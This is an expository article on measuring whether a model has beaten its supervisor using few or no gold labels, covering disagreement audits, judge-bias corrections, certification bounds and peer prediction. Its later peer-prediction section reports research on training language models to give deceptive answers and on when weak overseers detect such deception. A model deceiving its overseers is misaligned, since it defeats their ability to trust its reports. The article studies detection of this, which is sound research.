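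## How many trustworthy labels are needed, and where should they go?

Gold labels for hard problems are expensive, so developers have to decide where to use them. Finding out whether a model has surpassed its supervisor can take far fewer labels than measuring the model's accuracy.

### Auditing the disagreements

When the model and the supervisor give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the problem affects their accuracies equally. Only disagreements can put one ahead of the other:

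model's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = (disagreements the model wins − disagreements the supervisor wins) / all test problems

If a problem has more than two possible answers, both can be wrong in different ways, and neither wins.

Model A disagreed with its supervisor on 190 of 1,000 problems. Reliable arbiters who checked all 190 would find the model right on 150 and the supervisor right on 40, so the model would lead by 110 problems, or 11 percentage points. On Model B's 50 disagreements, they would find the model right on 10 and the supervisor right on 40, so the model would trail by 3 points. The arbiters would not need to check any other problem or know how accurate the supervisor is.

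They could also check a random sample of the disagreements. Let D be the share of the N test problems on which the two disagree, n the number of disagreements audited and q the share of those that the model wins. For two-answer problems:

lead = D(2q − 1)

(standard error)² = 4D²q(1 − q)/n + (2q − 1)²D(1 − D)/N

Suppose the arbiters audit 50 of Model A's disagreements with its supervisor and side with the model on 40. Its estimated lead is 0.19 × 0.6, or 11.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 16 points. These 50 labels are enough to show that Model A is better than its supervisor. Comparing the two on randomly chosen problems would take about 340 labels for an equally narrow interval, since most would go to problems on which the two agree.

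The interval is valid only if the developer chose the sample size in advance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated evaluators who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 cases. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of the runs. With a wider type of interval designed for repeated checking, the figure was 99.5%.

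Labels on the disagreements are also enough to identify the most accurate of several models. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers in 108 settings and found that these labels were always enough for accuracy, but never enough when the score penalized confident errors more heavily. Two models can give the same wrong answer with different confidence, and such a score penalizes the more confident one more. Developers who want a model to recognize when it is unsure therefore need labels on the agreements too.

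### Hiding whose answer is whose

Arbiters should see the two answers in random order, without being told which came from the model. Otherwise the model's developers might favor its answer, and specialists might favor a human colleague's.

Medical trials show how large this effect can be. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that when a yes-or-no outcome was a matter of judgment, assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated its benefit, with odds ratios averaging 36% more favorable than those of assessors who did not know. Studies that combined subjective and objective outcomes found almost no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, in trials that used both kinds of assessor on the same patients. Hiding the source therefore probably matters less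 for arithmetic than for a legal argument.

Arbiters may recognize the model's answer by its style, so someone may have to rewrite both answers in a common format. Including some problems on which the model and supervisor agree, each paired with a plausible wrong answer, would also keep arbiters from assuming that every case is a real dispute.

If arbiters wrongly decide a random 10% of Model A's disagreements with the supervisor, Model A's expected lead falls from 11 points to 8.8. Errors that consistently favor the supervisor are more serious because they can reverse the result. If arbiters shared the supervisor's misconceptions and wrongly rejected 56 of Model A's 150 corrections, they would conclude that the supervisor was ahead.

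### What the agreements hide

An example in the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests shows what this audit misses. A new test and an older one disagree on 9 of 220 patients. Judged by a reference standard, the new test is right in 8 of these cases and the older test in 1, which gives the new test a lead of 7 patients, or 3.2 percentage points. But both tests are wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree. The new test therefore makes 8 errors and the older one 15, but checking only the disagreements would find 1 and 8.

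The FDA says such a recheck can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The recheck can't give the ratio of the two tests' error rates or show how they would compare in a different population. But the difference in their accuracy among these 220 patients can be calculated from the 8 and the 1.

Revising the answer key after rechecking only the disagreements inflates scores in medicine as it does in exam audits. Medical researchers call the practice discrepant resolution. In the FDA's example, it raises the new test's apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although its true accuracy is 96.4%. Even settling the 9 disagreements by coin flip would raise apparent agreement to about 98% on average.

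*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard, says that experts generally advise against this practice. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a recent evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, followed that advice. A third test, run on 86 disputed results, supported the new test in 55. The researchers reported this but left the original results unchanged because the third test could also be wrong.

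Arbiters also have to sample the agreements to measure a model's accuracy. Suppose they check all 190 of Model A's disagreements and a random 100 of its 810 agreements, and find that 6 of the 100 are shared errors. The estimated shared-error rate is 0.81 × 6%, or 4.9% of all problems. Model A's accuracy is the 81% of problems where it agrees with the labels, minus the 4.9% that are shared errors, plus the 15% where it disagrees and is right. That comes to about 91%, give or take 4 points. Arbiters would find about 20 shared errors in a random 100 of Model B's agreements.

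Finding no errors in such a sample would not prove that all the agreed answers were correct. If 3% of them were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

The best way to divide a limited number of labels depends on what they are used to estimate. To estimate the lead, all of them should go to disagreements. To estimate accuracy, the usual rule divides them between agreements and disagreements in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. That would put about 72% of the labels on agreements for Model A and about 95% for Model B. Nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, so Ameur and colleagues recommend estimating them from a random pilot sample. They also give every case a minimum chance of an audit, so that every type of error has some chance of being found.

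### Correcting many cheap labels with a few gold ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large number of cheap scores with a small number of gold ones. The cheap scores can come from the supervisor or from a language model that acts as a judge. Developers average the cheap scores, then correct the average by the error they find on a random sample with gold labels:

estimated accuracy = average cheap score on the large set + average of (gold score − cheap score) on the small set

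Suppose a judge marks 70% of 10,000 answers correct. Specialists check another 200 and find that the judge passed 12 wrong answers and failed 4 correct ones. The judge overstated accuracy on those 200 by (12 − 4) / 200, or 4 points, so the estimated accuracy on the 10,000 is 66%.

The correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided that the 200 answers are a random sample of the same kind of problems. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. In this example the 95% interval is about ±4 points, compared with ±6.6 points from the 200 gold labels alone. To get ±4 points without the judge, specialists would have to check about 540 answers.

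The supervisor's labels help much less with a model like A. If we score each answer by its agreement with the supervisor, the average error is the rate of corrections minus the rate of shared errors. In a typical sample of 200 problems, Model A would make 30 corrections and 10 shared errors, so the method would add 10 points to its agreement score of 81% and correctly estimate 91%. But the interval would be ±6 points, wider than the ±4 points from the 200 gold labels alone, because the agreement scores are wrong so often that correcting them adds more uncertainty than they remove.

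A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the cheap scores a weight, λ:

estimated accuracy = average gold score + λ × (average cheap score on the large set − average cheap score on the small set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the scores based on supervisor labels. The best λ for Model A is about 0.15. At that weight, even an unlimited number of supervisor labels would help only as much as adding about 4% more gold labels.

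### Why the saving is at most half

Model A is an extreme case of a general limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, the judge's labels can reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half, however many labels the judge provides.

Their proof begins with the correlation ρ between the gold score and the cheap score. The most that cheap scores can do is multiply the effective number of gold labels by:

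1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge scores the model's answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the model solves the problems. The factor is then at most 2.

Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 problems wrong and the judge scores 10 of the model's answers wrongly. At best, the judge flags all 10 of the model's mistakes and 10 correct answers. Half of its flags are false alarms, and only gold labels can reveal that proportion. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. As both error rates fall, the factor approaches 2. The judge would help less if some of its 10 errors were missed mistakes instead of false alarms.

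The supervisor is far from this best case with Model A. It disagrees with 150 of the model's correct answers and only 40 of its 90 wrong ones, so ρ² is about 0.04.

The result applies when developers draw gold labels at random and want an unbiased estimate of one model's accuracy. It doesn't rule out the much larger saving from a disagreement audit, which chooses its problems deliberately and estimates only a difference in accuracy. A judge can also do better if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

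Dorner and colleagues then measured how much cheap labels could save on two benchmarks. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The savings factor was often well below 2, and it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, GPT-4 stood in for expert raters. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

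Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped a little. Llama-3.1-405B then slightly exceeded a factor of 2 when judging a model 5% less accurate than itself, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5. These judges are old, but newer judges face the same limit when they score models at least as accurate as themselves.

### A judge's error rates depend on the model

Another approach is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which here mean the shares of correct answers it passes and of wrong answers it rejects. The Rogan–Gladen formula, originally a way to estimate how common a disease is, then gives:

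accuracy = (share of answers passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Unlike the correction that assumes independent errors, this formula allows for a judge that makes more mistakes on the model's wrong answers than on its correct ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than this formula when both methods have plenty of data from the model under test. The formula is still attractive because developers can measure the two rates once and reuse them for other models without new gold labels.

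Estimating one model's accuracy using the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity on another model can give impossible results. The supervisor has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 44% when judging Model A, but 99% and 17% when judging Model B, even though the supervisor's labels are the same. Applying Model A's rates to Model B gives an estimated accuracy of 141%, and applying Model B's rates to Model A gives −10%.

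*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie. PPI++, which used separate gold labels for each model, ranked them correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points.

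Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model. A value near zero means the judge can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a large difference between models means the same error rates shouldn't be used for both. For one judge, the values were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

Having to estimate these rates also makes it harder to certify that a model is good enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers that a judge flags. Suppose the failure limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. The judge would then flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit.

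To keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model at 5%, the cutoff has to be lower. With 10,000 judge labels and known error rates, it would be about 29%. If the error rates are estimated from only 100 human labels, the cutoff drops to about 25%, and a model would need a true failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance of passing. With the 100 human labels alone, it would need a rate of about 18% for the same chance, so adding the judge's 10,000 labels barely helps.

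*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This can introduce a small bias, but it lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating separate rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when gold labels were scarce.

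Some biases can't be corrected with any number of cheap labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers and may prefer elaborate ones. Each answer's apparent quality is:

apparent quality = true quality + c × elaboration

Here c is the strength of the judge's preference for elaboration. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may simply like elaboration. Raising the estimate of their true quality and lowering c by the same amount predicts exactly the same choices. Tests on 48 sets of real judgments confirmed this, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change the result.

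Statistical corrections for this bias usually assume that elaborate answers are no better on average, so they can penalize real quality. Xu and colleagues use at least 10 trusted labels to check whether a correction helps. Alternatively, showing the judge short and long versions of the same content directly reveals its preference for length. This works because editors can change an answer's length without changing whether it is correct, which they could not do with a misconception.

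### Hard problems without gold labels

All these corrections need gold labels from the kind of problems developers will apply the corrections to. Specialists can label easy problems more cheaply, but the supervisor's error rates on those problems may not hold on hard ones, where errors may come from misconceptions rather than careless slips.

For example, Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since longer attempts probably differ in other ways. But correcting for the judges' average error rates on other agents still left estimates of success rates between 19 percentage points too low and 10 too high.

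In a simulation of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a correction based on average error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. When they instead checked a random sample of each agent's work, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. Measuring separate error rates for each task type was impractical because, with 48 types, even 4,800 gold labels left about a fifth of the agents' work in types with too few labels.

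If nobody can supply gold labels for some problems, the developer can report a range that covers every possible result on them. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, 20% of the cases had no usable labels, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts gave an estimate of 43.1%, below the range.

A disagreement audit can give a clear result even when some problems remain unsettled. Suppose arbiters can settle only 130 of Model A's 190 disagreements with the supervisor, and they find the model right on 115 and the supervisor right on 15. The model's overall lead would be between 4 points, if the supervisor were right on all 60 unsettled problems, and 16 points, if the model were. But if the arbiters could settle only 70, with the model right on 60 and the supervisor on 10, the result could be anything from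 a 7-point deficit to a 17-point lead, and labeling more of the easier problems would not narrow that range.

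## What can be measured with no trustworthy labels?

If nobody can settle any of the disagreements between a model and its supervisor, developers have only the problems, the model's answers and as many fallible labels as they can afford. Li and Cai proved that more of this data isn't enough to show whether the model has beaten its supervisor, because a different set of correct answers with different errors could have produced the same labels.

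A method that uses no gold labels must assume something about the errors. Researchers have proposed several assumptions, but a model that copies its supervisor can violate or exploit most of them.

| Method | What replaces gold labels | If the model copies the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from annotators' agreement | The model corrects at least as many errors as it repeats | It gets the highest possible score |
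| Accuracy estimates from agreement among judges | The judges' errors are independent | Both it and the supervisor look too accurate |
| Misfit theorem | The student is able to express the true rule | Its guaranteed improvement is zero |
| Consistency checks | Correct answers obey known logical rules | It passes if the supervisor's errors are consistent |
| Peer prediction | Participants share the same expectations about one another's answers | It can score well if the others make the same mistakes |

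### Bounds from the annotators' agreement

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu and colleagues use several people's labels for the same test problems to calculate an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, they certify the model as better than the average annotator.

The upper bound relies on the fact that two annotators always agree when both are right. Let a₁ and a₂ be their accuracies. If one annotator being right never makes the other less likely to be right, both are right on at least a₁ × a₂ of the problems, so they agree at least that often. Agreement on wrong answers can only raise the total. Averaging over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, gives:

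average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

Suppose five annotators are each right on 80% of two-answer problems and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the problems. Of the 25 pairs, 5 match an annotator with themselves and have 100% agreement. The average agreement is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.68) / 25, or 74.4%, and its square root is about 86%. Without the self-pairs, the average is 68% and its square root is about 82%, a tighter figure that Xu and colleagues use as an approximation.

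For the lower bound, Xu and colleagues combine the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote, and score the model against the result. This score is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy if, on the items where the combined label is wrong, the model gives the correct answer at least as often as it repeats the label's error. They assume that on those items the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

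The majority vote of the five annotators is right on 94% of the problems, so a perfect model would score 94% against it. This is above the annotators' limit of 86%, so the model gets the certificate. About 700 test problems would be enough for 95% confidence, by the paper's formula for sampling error. The certificate shows only that the model is better than the average annotator, not that it is better than the majority vote, which is itself 94% accurate.

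Obradović assumes that a medical test tends to repeat the reference's errors, which makes the agreement score an upper bound instead. We can't tell from the labels alone which assumption is right. Xu and colleagues' assumption holds for Model A but not for Model B.

If the annotators share all their errors, they always agree, so their upper bound is 100% and no model can be certified. If they share only some of their errors, a perfect model can fail certification while a model that copies their errors passes. Suppose a misconception makes all five annotators wrong on the same 10% of the problems, and independent errors bring each annotator's accuracy down to 80%. Their upper bound is now 93%, and their majority vote is 89% accurate. A perfect model scores 89% and is not certified, while a model that copies the majority vote scores 100% and is certified.

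That copier is 89% accurate, so it is better than the average annotator. But the method can also certify a model that is worse. Suppose the annotators all get the same half of the problems right, and each independently has a 40% chance of getting each of the other problems right. Their average accuracy is 70% and their upper bound is 90%. On the harder half, the majority is right less often than a single annotator, so its overall accuracy is only 66%. A copier of the majority is also 66% accurate, but it scores 100%, and the method certifies it as better than the average annotator.

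Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on pictures of colored shapes, where a computer could count which color or shape was most common. Ten annotators labeled 100 pictures for each task, and individuals averaged 84% accuracy on colors and 54% on shapes. On shape pictures where the human label was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%, so the assumption held for both. But these models had trained on separate computer-generated pictures, not on the annotators' answers, so they could not have learned the annotators' mistakes.

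Xu and colleagues then applied the method to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 problems and five annotators for each. The upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy was 90.4%. SemBERT, a language model, scored 91.9%, and the method gave more than 99.9% confidence that it had surpassed the average annotator. That figure accounts for sampling error but depends on the method's assumptions being true. Models for this test usually learn from labels by similar annotators, so SemBERT may have learned some of their errors. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few gold labels, where possible, to check the assumptions.

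### Estimating accuracy from three judges

Agreement can give an estimate of each judge's accuracy, not just a bound, if the judges' errors are independent. Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this in 1979, and the simplest version takes only a little algebra. Suppose three judges answer two-answer problems, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Let s₁₂ be the share of problems on which judges 1 and 2 agree. Independence implies:

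2s₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. For judge 1, the solution is:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2s₁₂ − 1)(2s₁₃ − 1) / (2s₂₃ − 1)

If judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% and 2 and 3 agree 62%, the right-hand side is (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64. Judge 1 is therefore either 90% or 10% accurate. In the 10% solution, the judges are wrong wherever they are right in the 90% solution. Developers have to rule it out by assuming that the judges do better than chance. With only two judges, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

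*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves a more general version in which a judge can be better at recognizing one answer than the other. Three judges can vote in eight ways, and the frequencies of those patterns narrow each judge's accuracy on each answer, and the share of problems with each correct answer, to two possible solutions again.

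Dependence defeats the method because it treats judges who make the same mistakes as if they had both found the truth. Suppose the three judges are the supervisor, one of our two models and an outsider who is 80% accurate and whose errors are independent of the others'. The formula gives these estimates:

| Model in the trio | Supervisor (true accuracy 80%) | Model | Outsider (true accuracy 80%) |
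|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (true accuracy 91%) | 84% | 96% | 77% |
| Model B (true accuracy 77%) | 100% | 95% | 68% |

With Model A, the estimates are off by 3 to 5 points, and they correctly rank the model above its supervisor. With Model B, the method estimates that the supervisor makes no errors. The estimates for Model B and the outsider therefore equal their rates of agreement with the supervisor, which is the score the method was meant to replace.

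An impossible estimate can sometimes reveal that judges' errors are dependent. In a finite test, the share of problems whose correct answer is "yes" must be a ratio of two whole numbers. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that when errors are dependent, the estimate of that share almost always contains an irrational square root. But real judges' errors are nearly always at least slightly dependent, so this check would reject almost every trio of judges.

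In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) searched for trios of judges that were close to independent and rejected those with clearly unreasonable estimates. The results were sometimes accurate to within 1%, but even small correlations between judges remained difficult to handle. Scoring judges against their own majority vote is worse in one respect, because it always produces plausible numbers, even when its assumptions have failed.

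Medical researchers use similar calculations for diseases that have no perfect test. Severe infections may be easier for every test to detect, which makes the tests' errors dependent. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took five tests, repeating the simulation 1,000 times for each pattern of dependence. Treating dependent tests as independent gave biased estimates. The researchers recommend a more flexible model that allows for dependence even when it may not exist, because it loses little precision. But their flexible models assumed that one test, modeled on a bacterial culture, was independent of the other four. Developers would similarly need at least one judge known not to share the supervisor's mistakes.

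### When the student can't reproduce the labels

A student's failure to match its supervisor's labels can be informative if we know how it was trying to match them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result for regression, where the answers are numbers and the error is the average squared difference from the correct answer. They call the student's average squared difference from the supervisor's labels its misfit. Under certain conditions:

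student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student must be able to express the true rule. The set of functions it can learn must also be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of any two of its functions. Charikar and colleagues note that the set is convex when developers train only a network's last, linear layer. Finally, training must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's labels.

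Suppose a courier charges $10 per kilogram, and the student can learn any rule that multiplies the weight by a fixed price.

| Weight | Correct charge | Supervisor's label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | $10 | $15 | $11 |
| 2 kg | $20 | $20 | $22 |

The student learns a price of $11 per kilogram, which fits the two labels best. The supervisor's error is (5² + 0²) / 2, or 12.5. The misfit is (4² + 2²) / 2, or 10. The student's error is (1² + 2²) / 2, or 2.5, which is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

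The proof treats the true rule, the supervisor and the student as the corners of a triangle, with the student at the closest point to the supervisor that it can reach. By convexity, the student could also move a little way towards the true rule, but this can't bring it closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and the Pythagorean theorem, extended to such angles, gives the inequality.

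The theorem guarantees no improvement for a student that copies its supervisor. If the supervisor had answered $11 and $22, the student could have reproduced both labels, and its misfit and guaranteed improvement would be zero. In a related result, *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) finds that a student that overfits the supervisor's labels with unlimited training data approaches the supervisor's performance, which gives a theoretical reason to stop training early. Not all disagreement counts as misfit. A model that guesses at random disagrees with the supervisor a great deal, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it hasn't fitted the labels as closely as it can.

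The weakness is the assumption that the student can express the true rule. Suppose the courier instead charges $5 per kilogram plus a fixed fee of $10. The correct charges are then $15 and $20, so the supervisor was right both times. The labels, the student's answers and the misfit haven't changed, but the student's error is now 10 and the supervisor's is zero. For linear students like this one, Li and Cai show that the improvement equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student filters out, minus the error the student would have made with gold labels. That is 10 − 0 with the first price list and 0 − 10 with the second. A developer who didn't know the correct charges couldn't tell whether the student's error was 10 lower than the supervisor's or 10 higher.

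Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the true rule and that train on a limited number of examples. This version adds error terms to the inequality. One grows with the square root of the student's smallest achievable error. The others shrink only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as many examples. Even when the error terms are negligible, the theorem gives only the student's improvement over the supervisor, and calculating the student's error requires knowing the supervisor's.

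Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, measuring error by cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The student must average the predictions of k simple classifiers and minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the reverse of the usual direction. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The improvement is then at least the misfit, apart from an error term that shrinks as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends the original theorem to this divergence, again for convex sets of functions.

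Neither cross-entropy nor a reduction in it determines accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 51% on nine two-answer problems and 1% on a tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and its average cross-entropy is 1.07. A student that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on eight of these problems and 49% on the other two has a lower average cross-entropy of 0.23, but its accuracy is only 80%.

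Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their method with small GPT-2 models on four language datasets. The students always had a lower loss than their supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, so using it as a guaranteed minimum would have overstated the gain. One significant reason was that the students couldn't fully express the true rule, even when trained on gold labels. When the researchers replaced the gold labels with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student could express, the misfit and the improvement matched more closely. Developers without gold labels could not have checked either comparison.

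### What contradictions can reveal

Fluri and colleagues use consistency checks to find contradictions in a model's answers. These checks rely on what people know about how correct answers must relate to one another. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

The main example is Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than people. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change its rating. In 200,000 randomly generated positions like this, rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Another check, which applies to more positions, is to swap the two players' positions. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, the swap changed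 the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases.

Leela can also contradict its own advice. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate may partly reflect how the testers chose their examples.

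Contradictions can place an upper bound on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, divided into 500 pairs, and contradicts itself in 30 of the pairs. At least 30 answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 97%. This bound could show that the model is worse than a supervisor known to be 98% accurate, but such a bound can never show that a model is better than its supervisor, because a model with no contradictions could still be wrong about everything.

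Forecasting has many suitable rules. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. The 100-meter world record predicted for a later year can't be slower than the one predicted for an earlier year. Bayes' rule requires that P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023 and recorded how often they broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

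| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column shows why developers shouldn't optimize a model for one check and treat the result as general improvement. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, it nearly stopped breaking the first rule, but it did slightly worse on reworded questions and no better on Bayes' rule. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question would satisfy all three rules without giving any information about the future.

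A model that copies a supervisor's careless slips may contradict itself, because a slip on one question needn't appear on a related one. A misconception is harder to catch because it can produce consistent errors. Someone who thinks a country's largest city is always its capital will say that Sydney is Australia's capital and that Canberra isn't, however we word the questions. A model that copies this person will give the same answers and pass a consistency check. A question that connects the belief to another fact, such as where Australia's parliament meets, might expose the error, but only if the testers think to ask it and the supervisor is right about the parliament.

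### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction began as a way to reward people for honest reports that nobody could check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert even though it may be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read, the source, earns:

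score = log P(target's answer, after reading the source) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 20% probability at first and 40% after reading the source's answer. The source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Each participant serves as the source for every target, and its scores are summed. The expert judges the full written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so the method works on answers that can't be put to a simple vote.

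The method assumes that being well informed should help a participant predict the answers of less-informed ones. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who falls for the trick can't reproduce the correct solution.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others and the expert are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the result for large, diverse groups whose expectations differ within limits.

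In both versions, a participant is honest if it reports the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. A model that believes its supervisor's misconception and reports it is honest in this sense.

### Why weaker experts sometimes did better

The experiments mostly tested whether peer prediction scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model.

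The scores generally detected deception better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert. The method still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, while direct judgments did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The paper compares the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the testimony, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

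An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a model higher than the deceptive version on 80% of questions when the model had 3 billion parameters, and on 54% when the model was the same size as the expert. The pattern had exceptions, such as an expert with 7 billion parameters that reached 81% with models of only 1.5 billion.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting honest mistakes. Across individual answers, the scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues explain that even good scores tend to have low correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome, but that can't account for a negative correlation. Averaged within subjects, the scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer who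 validated the method on mathematics could therefore rank models in the wrong order on other subjects.

### Can peer prediction reward a shared misconception?

For example, suppose five participants answer a question with two possible answers, and four of them share a misconception. The expert initially considers the answers equally likely. After reading one participant's answer, it assigns an 80% probability to each of the others giving the same answer. Each misled participant matches three of the other four and scores an average of 0.12 per target. The participant with the correct answer matches nobody and scores an average of −0.92.

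The correct participant could do better if the expert knew about the misconception, since a correct answer might then help the expert predict the others' mistake. A solution that explained the misconception would also help. But the expert or the participant would have to recognize it, which is least likely when everyone learned it from the same supervisor.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four, but didn't test shared misconceptions. When Mistral-7B was the expert and at least half the participants were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored higher. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. In another test, with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, the method still detected deception and again did better with weaker experts.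 It therefore does more than reward similarity to the majority, but it can still fail when a large enough group makes the same errors.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which describes a related method, assumes that the models' reports are independent given the truth, because each model runs separately. But running models separately doesn't remove mistakes they have already learned, and models often make the same ones. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) notes that two workers' answers share at most as much information as either answer carries about the task. Even that upper limit doesn't measure correctness, because a worker who swaps every "yes" and "no" conveys as much information as one who gets everything right.

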